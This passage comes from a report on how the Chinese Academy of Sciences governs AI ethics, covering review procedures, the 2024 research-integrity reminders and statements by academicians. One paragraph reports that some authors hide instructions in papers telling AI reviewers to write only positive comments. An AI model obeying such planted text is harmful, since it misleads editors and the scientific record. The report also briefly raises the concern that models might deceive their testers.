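| Registration of the project on the national platform | Institute | 30 days after approval |
| Follow-up review | Institute's committee | Generally every 6 months or less |
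| Annual report to the national platform | Institute | 31 March |

The project leader first assesses the project's risks and submits an application. The application must describe how the algorithms work, where the data come from, how the team will test the software, who will use it and who is funding the project. It must also include a plan for monitoring risks and handling emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules. The committee can ask once for anything missing. The 30 days begin only when the committee accepts the application, and there is no deadline for accepting it, so the committee can delay a project without breaking any rule.

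The bus is too risky for the simplified procedure, so at least five committee members meet to review it. They might ask whether the training data include enough children and wheelchair users, what the bus does in fog or when a sensor fails, and how quickly a person can take over. If they reject the project or want changes, they must give reasons. A project leader who still disagrees after the appeal can take the case to the CAS Ethics Committee under the academy's own rules.

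The members must also decide whether the project is on the high-risk list. The buses are almost certainly on it, since their software is highly autonomous and people could die. In less obvious cases, this decision is the weakest point in the procedure because the rules do not define a "high degree of autonomy". If a committee decides that a human supervisor in a control room makes its system less than highly autonomous, no outside expert will see the project unless someone complains or an inspector notices.

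Once the institute's committee has given preliminary approval, the institute asks for expert re-examination. Research institutions directly under central bodies apply to their supervising department, not the province. For this institute that most likely means CAS, because the 2022 order makes the Ethics Committee responsible for organising such panels. The panel must have at least five members, including leading specialists in the field and experts in ethics and law. Nobody from the committee that did the first review can serve on it. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The institute's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

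If every stage goes smoothly, the two reviews take about two months. The institute then registers the project, with its plan and both reviews, on the national platform and reports it to the CAS Ethics Committee. CAS also asks for its own annual report, due two months before the national one.

The project leader must report any change in the risks during the work. If the team later wanted to run the buses at night or at higher speeds, the committee would have to decide whether this was a major change. If so, both reviews would start again. The committee can stop the project at any time.

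### The pilot programme

In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme to put the AI rules into practice. The programme starts in provinces and province-level cities that already have a national pilot zone for the AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The ministry gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as examples of the risks that made review necessary.

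According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the pilot regions are to write detailed provincial rules, help institutions set up committees, try out service centres and turn what they learn into technical standards. They are also to improve how they circulate information about reviews. The report also says a national network will monitor ethical risks, issue warnings, write training materials and hold regular "ethics classes".

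The programme was still at an early stage in late August. Vice-minister Xin Guobin spoke about AI policy at a government press conference on 26 August, when the ministry was organising ethics review and services in several cities, according to the newspaper Chengdu Shangbao. The Beijing News reported that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, but that figure covers AI standards in general and does not measure how many projects committees have reviewed.

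The programme will probably affect CAS institutes only indirectly, because it works through provinces and the institutes answer to CAS. For instance, an institute with a weak committee could commission a provincial service centre. That might be an improvement, because the careers of the centre's staff would not depend on the institute's director.

### Compliance and the reviewers' competence

Nobody appears to have published national figures on how many AI institutions have a working committee, or how many projects the committees have refused, so the evidence on compliance is limited and mostly indirect.

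Some evidence suggests that the rules are at least reaching the institutes. The Institute of Physics reprinted the full text of the AI Measures in its discipline newsletter for May 2026, under the heading of research integrity. But the ethics charter of USTC's Suzhou branch, published two weeks after the AI Measures became public, does not list them among the rules it is based on. The branch's leaders had approved the charter in January. Institutions that wrote their charters under the 2023 rules will have to check whether their committees have the AI expertise that the AI Measures require.

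The industry ministry acknowledges in its explanation of the rules that AI companies' problems include inadequate technical methods, incomplete standards and a shortage of governance tools. Academic institutes may have more expertise, but they presumably work with the same incomplete standards. Their committees would struggle to check a claim that a large model is "controllable" because there is no agreed way to measure controllability.

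Liu Junrong, the medical ethicist who complained of uneven committees, also doubts that better committees would be enough. Liu told Zhang Fan that researchers have to follow the approved plan in substance, not only on paper, and that developers should make a technology's aims match human values. Liu was again talking about medicine, where a doctor or patient may notice when a team departs from its plan. AI research often involves no patient, and a team can change its training data or give a model new tools without anyone outside noticing.

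Under these rules, an AI developer's own committee does most of the review. An institution knows its projects best and can step in early, but it has the same conflict of interest as CAS headquarters. Geopolitechs compares the continuing checks on AI projects to the regulation of medicines, but this is too generous, because a drug regulator examines the evidence itself before a medicine goes on sale.

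Reviewing individual projects is also an awkward way to control general-purpose models. The committee has to approve a project before it starts, when neither applicants nor reviewers can know what the finished model will be able to do. If the project is not on the high-risk list, up to a year can pass before the next review. Until then, the committee will learn of a dangerous new ability only if the project leader recognises and reports it.

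## What CAS bodies and leaders have said about AI, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, CAS bodies published far more about how scientists should use AI than about whether AI systems are themselves dangerous. Most of it came from the Research Integrity Committee and the academicians' ethics committee. The Science and Technology Ethics Committee has made no known public statement on AI.

### The pause letter and the academicians' code, 2023

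In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. CAS's English-language ethics page carries an undated comment on the letter. The commentator starts from the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved it. On this view, a pause is a way to work out which research is acceptable by studying its risks, not only a demand to halt.

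That reading of the letter is sympathetic, but the commentator works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), which is separate from CAS. Although CAS thought the comment worth showing to foreign readers, that doesn't mean it supported a pause.

In early August 2023, a few months after the letter, the academicians' presidium issued a new code of conduct that limits what academicians may say in public. It was the first revision in nine years, according to Jiang (2023) in *Chinese Academy of Sciences amends regulations for academics*. The code has 33 provisions, and a new chapter lists banned behaviour. Academicians may not publicly express academic opinions outside their own field. They also may not attend certain banquets, or use their title at most events unconnected to the two national academies, academic associations or journals. The presidium was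 probably thinking of academicians who lend their prestige to businesses and causes they know little about.

The rule helps debate on AI, since a famous chemist can easily mislead the public about language models. But many questions about AI's dangers belong to more than one field. Whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, is a question for both biologists and computer scientists, and a biologist who answers it has to make claims about what the model can do. Under the code, academicians should also follow and judge trends in science and technology, which is hard to do for AI without leaving their own field.

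It is unclear how strictly CAS applies the rule. Hu Haiyan, who studies the structural dynamics of aircraft, has spoken about AI several times as chair of the academicians' ethics committee, so an official role seems to give some protection. An academician without such a role has more reason to be careful, particularly because complaints go to that same committee. The code does not apply to the ordinary researchers who do most of CAS's AI work.

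### The eight reminders of September 2024

The Research Integrity Committee issued its AI reminder to CAS staff and students on 10 September 2024. Most of the reminder's eight points relate to a specific stage of research.

| Stage | What the committee accepts | What it asks for | What it opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a topic and reading the literature | Using AI to follow a field and collect references | Checks that the output is true and accurate | Unchecked AI-written surveys, topic proposals and literature reviews |
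| 2. Applications | AI-generated content | A full declaration, and responsibility for the content | Unchecked AI-written applications |
| 3. Data | AI-generated simulation or test data; AI analysis of raw data | A full declaration | Treating AI-generated data as experimental data |
| 4. Figures, audio and video | Help from AI | Labels on generated content, and a declaration | Having AI produce them directly |
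| 5. Writing up results | Help with existing theory and methods, language, translation and format checks | (See point 7) | AI-generated content as the core innovation; whole papers or reference lists by AI |
| 6. Peer review | Nothing specified | The review organiser's approval before any material goes into a tool | AI-written reviews |
| 7. Any use of AI | Use that the researcher declares | The tool's name, version and date, and how the researcher used it | Undeclared use |
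| 8. Choosing a tool | Services registered with the state | Registration | Misuse that harms data security, intellectual property or privacy |

If a chemist measures 40 samples and uses a model to predict the values of another 20, reporting all 60 values as measurements would go against the third point. The chemist may use the predictions if the paper presents them as simulated and gives the details that the seventh point requires.

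Software that removes noise from microscope images is harder to classify. It analyses raw data, which is acceptable if declared, but a powerful enough program will fill in details that the microscope never recorded. The committee gave no test for when this amounts to the AI producing the image.

The committee's strictest rule is on peer review. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot and asks for a report does two things wrong: having AI write the review and uploading confidential material without permission. The upload is the only thing in the text that the committee says people "must not" (不得) do, while it "opposes" other practices. Declaring the use of AI does not make an AI-written review acceptable. A reviewer who writes the report and then has AI correct the English is probably within the rules if the organiser has approved the tool, although the committee mentions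 language help only for authors.

The fifth point may become outdated. If a model finds the proof of a theorem, a CAS mathematician who presents that proof as a paper's main result would go against the reminder, even with a full declaration of AI use. The committee seems to have assumed that AI would assist with research and that people would have the ideas.

The eighth point excludes foreign chatbots that have no Chinese registration. It is less clear whether it also excludes an open model that a laboratory downloads and runs on its own computers, because such a model may not count as a "service".

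The committee set no penalties and left training to the institutes, which are to adapt the advice to their disciplines. It wrote the reminder for scientists as users of AI. A team that trains models at the Institute of Automation can learn from it how to declare its use of a chatbot, but not how to tell whether its own model is safe.

In July 2026 CASS released its own trial norms for AI-assisted research and launched an academic ethics review committee, Xinhua reported. The norms are similar to CAS's, which may add to the confusion over names, but neither they nor the committee has any authority over CAS.

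### Hu Haiyan and the academicians' symposia

A month after the reminder, on 14 October 2024, the academicians' ethics committee held its first international symposium. CASAD's *2024 Science and Technology International Ethics Symposium Held in Shanghai* (2024) names CAS's Institutes of Science and Development and its Shanghai branch as the organisers. Hu later said that more than ten well-known foreign scholars had attended. Hu also said that the participants had agreed on several points about AI and about life science and medicine, but did not say what the points were.

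That remark comes from an interview with the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* on 24 March 2025, *胡海岩：加强科技伦理治理 遴选培养优秀人才* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a powerful chatbot, and Hu, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, worried that graduate students would use it to write their theses. He said the students saw it as a convenient writing tool. He used this disagreement to argue that developers, users and scholars have different aims, so governing a technology requires them to negotiate.

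Hu then named three tasks. The first was for universities and institutes to tighten their ethics review and make it count in job assessments and promotions. At present, a researcher gains little by taking a review seriously. The second was for them to teach ethics more widely. According to Hu, all medical students in China study it, but coverage is patchier in science, engineering and agriculture, and too few teachers can run a full ethics course or build ethics into a technical one. The third was research on how to regulate new technologies and their markets, with self-driving vehicles, machine translation and brain-computer interfaces as examples.

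On international rules, Hu thought that ethics governance should fit each country's stage of development, and that China should speak for developing countries as well as itself. Countries could still share common principles under this approach, but a single global limit on AI development would be hard to agree on.

The committee devoted its next symposium, on 26 September 2025 in Beijing, entirely to research integrity. More than 70 people attended, according to CASAD's *Symposium on Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). Hu warned that tools for detecting AI text lag behind the tools that generate it, so plagiarism checks are becoming less effective. Mei Hong, an academician at Peking University, said that generative AI makes fabrication quick and easy, and that reviewers find the results harder to spot because they are well organised and grammatical.

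Mei also raised problems that the 2024 reminder does not settle. One is whether a scientist who repeats a fact invented by a model has made an honest mistake or committed misconduct. Under the reminder the scientist should have checked, which suggests blame, but the committee did not say how much checking is enough. Another is that some authors hide instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to write only positive comments. The ban on AI-written reviews would defeat this trick if every reviewer obeyed it, but these authors presumably expect that some will not. The reminder has no rule against hiding such instructions.

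At a meeting in 2025, Tan Tieniu, by then Party secretary of Nanjing University, worried about the long-term effects of false AI content entering the scientific literature. Tan called AI both an "Aladdin's Lamp" and a "Pandora's Box" for research. The 2021 *Bulletin* paper Tan co-wrote had covered a much wider range of concerns, from fatal crashes to AI weapons. Tan's 2025 remarks were narrower because of the meeting's theme, and they do not show that Tan had stopped worrying about the other dangers.

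In July 2026, when the Academic Divisions were promoting a new series of books on the ethics of science and technology, Hu described technology as a useful tool that can also become a source of risk, and promised that the series would not avoid sensitive subjects (Hu Minqi, *科学家精神领航，让科技向善而行*, 2026). The AI problems the article names are data ownership, privacy and biased algorithms. The committee has also commissioned a study of the ethics of digital technology.

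That article, published on 8 July 2026, still listed Hu as chair. The next day the academicians' general assembly elected members of a new presidium. Ke Xun's account of the assembly mentions reports by the special committees but no new committee chairs, and no later announcement has been found, so it is unclear whether Hu is still chair.

Hainan Medical University and a CAS research centre on scientific norms and ethics were to hold the second international symposium in Haikou in November 2026, according to a CAS notice of 21 September. By early December, no report had been found confirming that the meeting took place or describing its conclusions. AI may not have been the main subject, given that a medical university was a co-organiser.

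### Zeng Yi and the Ethics Committee's panel on AI

Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation has the most visible role in AI safety of any CAS scientist. Zeng directs the institute's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

Zeng has also chaired the Ethics Committee's professional committee on information technology and AI since 2021, according to the list of posts on the website of BrainCog, a brain-inspired AI project that Zeng leads. The Ethics Committee is therefore older than the Party group's order of October 2022. Zeng and He Hongping, the Ethics Committee's chair in 2025, are the only people publicly connected with it, although the chair of a professional committee need not be a member of the main committee. The BrainCog website lists Zeng's post twice, under two different English names, which adds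 to the confusion over translations.

Most of Zeng's other posts are outside CAS. They include seats on the UN's advisory body on AI, expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and two national committees, one on AI governance and the other a subcommittee on AI under the national science ethics committee.

In October 2025 Zeng spoke at a Beijing conference of ANSO, an alliance of science organisations that CAS helped to found. ANSO (2025) reports that Zeng discussed how people and AI could live together in the long term. Zeng wanted scientists to understand better why AI systems behave as they do, and to start early on basic research into self-awareness, empathy and moral reasoning in AI.

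Unlike the 2021 *Bulletin* paper, which treated AI as a tool, Zeng's programme makes the character of the AI system part of the safety problem. One objection is that a system with some self-awareness might be harder to control, and nobody knows how to verify that a machine's moral reasoning is sincere. Zeng could reply that developers may create such systems anyway, so it would be better to study these abilities first.

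At the same session, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, launched a research network and released a joint document on what scholars should do about AI: take a long view of AI science, think carefully about effects on society and the environment, advise policymakers, and help the public understand AI's risks. For academicians, helping the public understand these risks could conflict with the 2023 code.

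None of this is CAS policy. In its account, ANSO identifies Zeng by the two research posts and does not mention the Ethics Committee, so there is no reason to think Zeng was speaking for the committee.

### Hou Jianguo and Wu Zhaohui

CAS president Hou has said more about using AI to strengthen Chinese science than about AI's risks. In excerpts from a Xinhua interview, published by China Daily as *Talent cultivation key to self-reliance in sci-tech* (2025), he said CAS aimed to produce more than 100,000 outstanding young scientists before 2035. He listed AI first among the fields that need them, ahead of quantum technology, integrated circuits, biotechnology and advanced nuclear energy. He doesn't mention the dangers of any of these fields in the published excerpts.

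Hou came closer to discussing risk at the Party group's summer meeting of 27–30 July 2026. China Science Daily's *中国科学院党组召开2026年夏季扩大会议* (2026) reports that he included the governance of science ethics and safety (安全, which can also mean security) in a list of priorities, after research facilities, staff, policy advice and international cooperation. He did not mention AI. Most of the speech was about reorganising CAS so that its institutes could work together on large national tasks.

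Wu Zhaohui is the CAS leader best qualified to speak about AI, but Wu's best-known remarks on AI safety predate the move to CAS. In November 2023, Wu represented the Chinese government as a vice-minister of science and technology at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and called for international cooperation on AI safety and for all countries to have an equal right to develop and use AI. China also signed the summit's declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The newspaper accounts of the July 2026 assembly and of the Party group's summer meeting contain no remarks by Wu on AI.

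### Declarations and new bodies in late 2026

In autumn 2026 CAS helped to host two events on AI at which people from outside CAS did most of the speaking. On 15 October the office of the Academic Divisions and three partners organised lectures on AI governance and ethics for Beijing officials. The Beijing News named three main lecturers, two from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one, Ji Xiangyang, from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Ji argued for building ethical limits into AI research from the start. Zheng Xiaolong of the CAS Institute of Automation took part only in the discussion afterwards.

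Four days later the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, opened its mid-term members' meeting in Beijing, with CAS as one of four local hosts. The academician Zhu Yongguan, a vice-president of the council, presented a Beijing declaration on science at the meeting (Gao and Jin, 2026, *2026国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话在京开幕*). The declaration calls for responsible AI to meet global challenges. Science and Technology Daily lists this among its main aims, along with open international science and public trust. The word "responsible" implies some concern about harm, but the emphasis is on using AI to help with other problems, such as sustainable development.

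The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics (中国科技伦理学会), founded on 27 November 2026, could become more important than either event. Its first president is Mei Hong, an academician who spoke at the 2025 symposium. The society intends to supply research for ethics standards, policies and laws, Gao Yali reported in China Science Daily, a CAS newspaper. It answers to the China Association for Science and Technology, not to CAS, and has its secretariat at Fudan University in Shanghai.

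### Why CAS talks mostly about research tools

The simplest explanation for the emphasis on research tools is that dealing with problems in their use is the job of CAS's integrity bodies. Nearly every CAS scientist can use a chatbot, but only a few institutes build advanced models. A retracted paper also embarrasses the academy immediately, while a poorly understood model may cause no visible trouble for years.

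There is a reasonable case for starting there, because fabricated data can do harm in any field, including AI safety, where policymakers depend on honestly reported test results. CAS was also one of the ten issuers of the 2026 AI Review Measures, which are part of the national rules on AI systems, and its leaders may feel a separate statement would add little.

But those rules leave the hard technical judgements to each institute's committee. The 2024 reminder and the published accounts of the symposia give no guidance on how to decide whether a model is controllable or might deceive the people testing it. The AI harms that the academicians' side mentions most often, privacy and bias, are largely separate issues. The Ethics Committee's AI panel would be the natural body to write such guidance, and Zeng is clearly interested in the subject, but no guidance from the panel has come to light.
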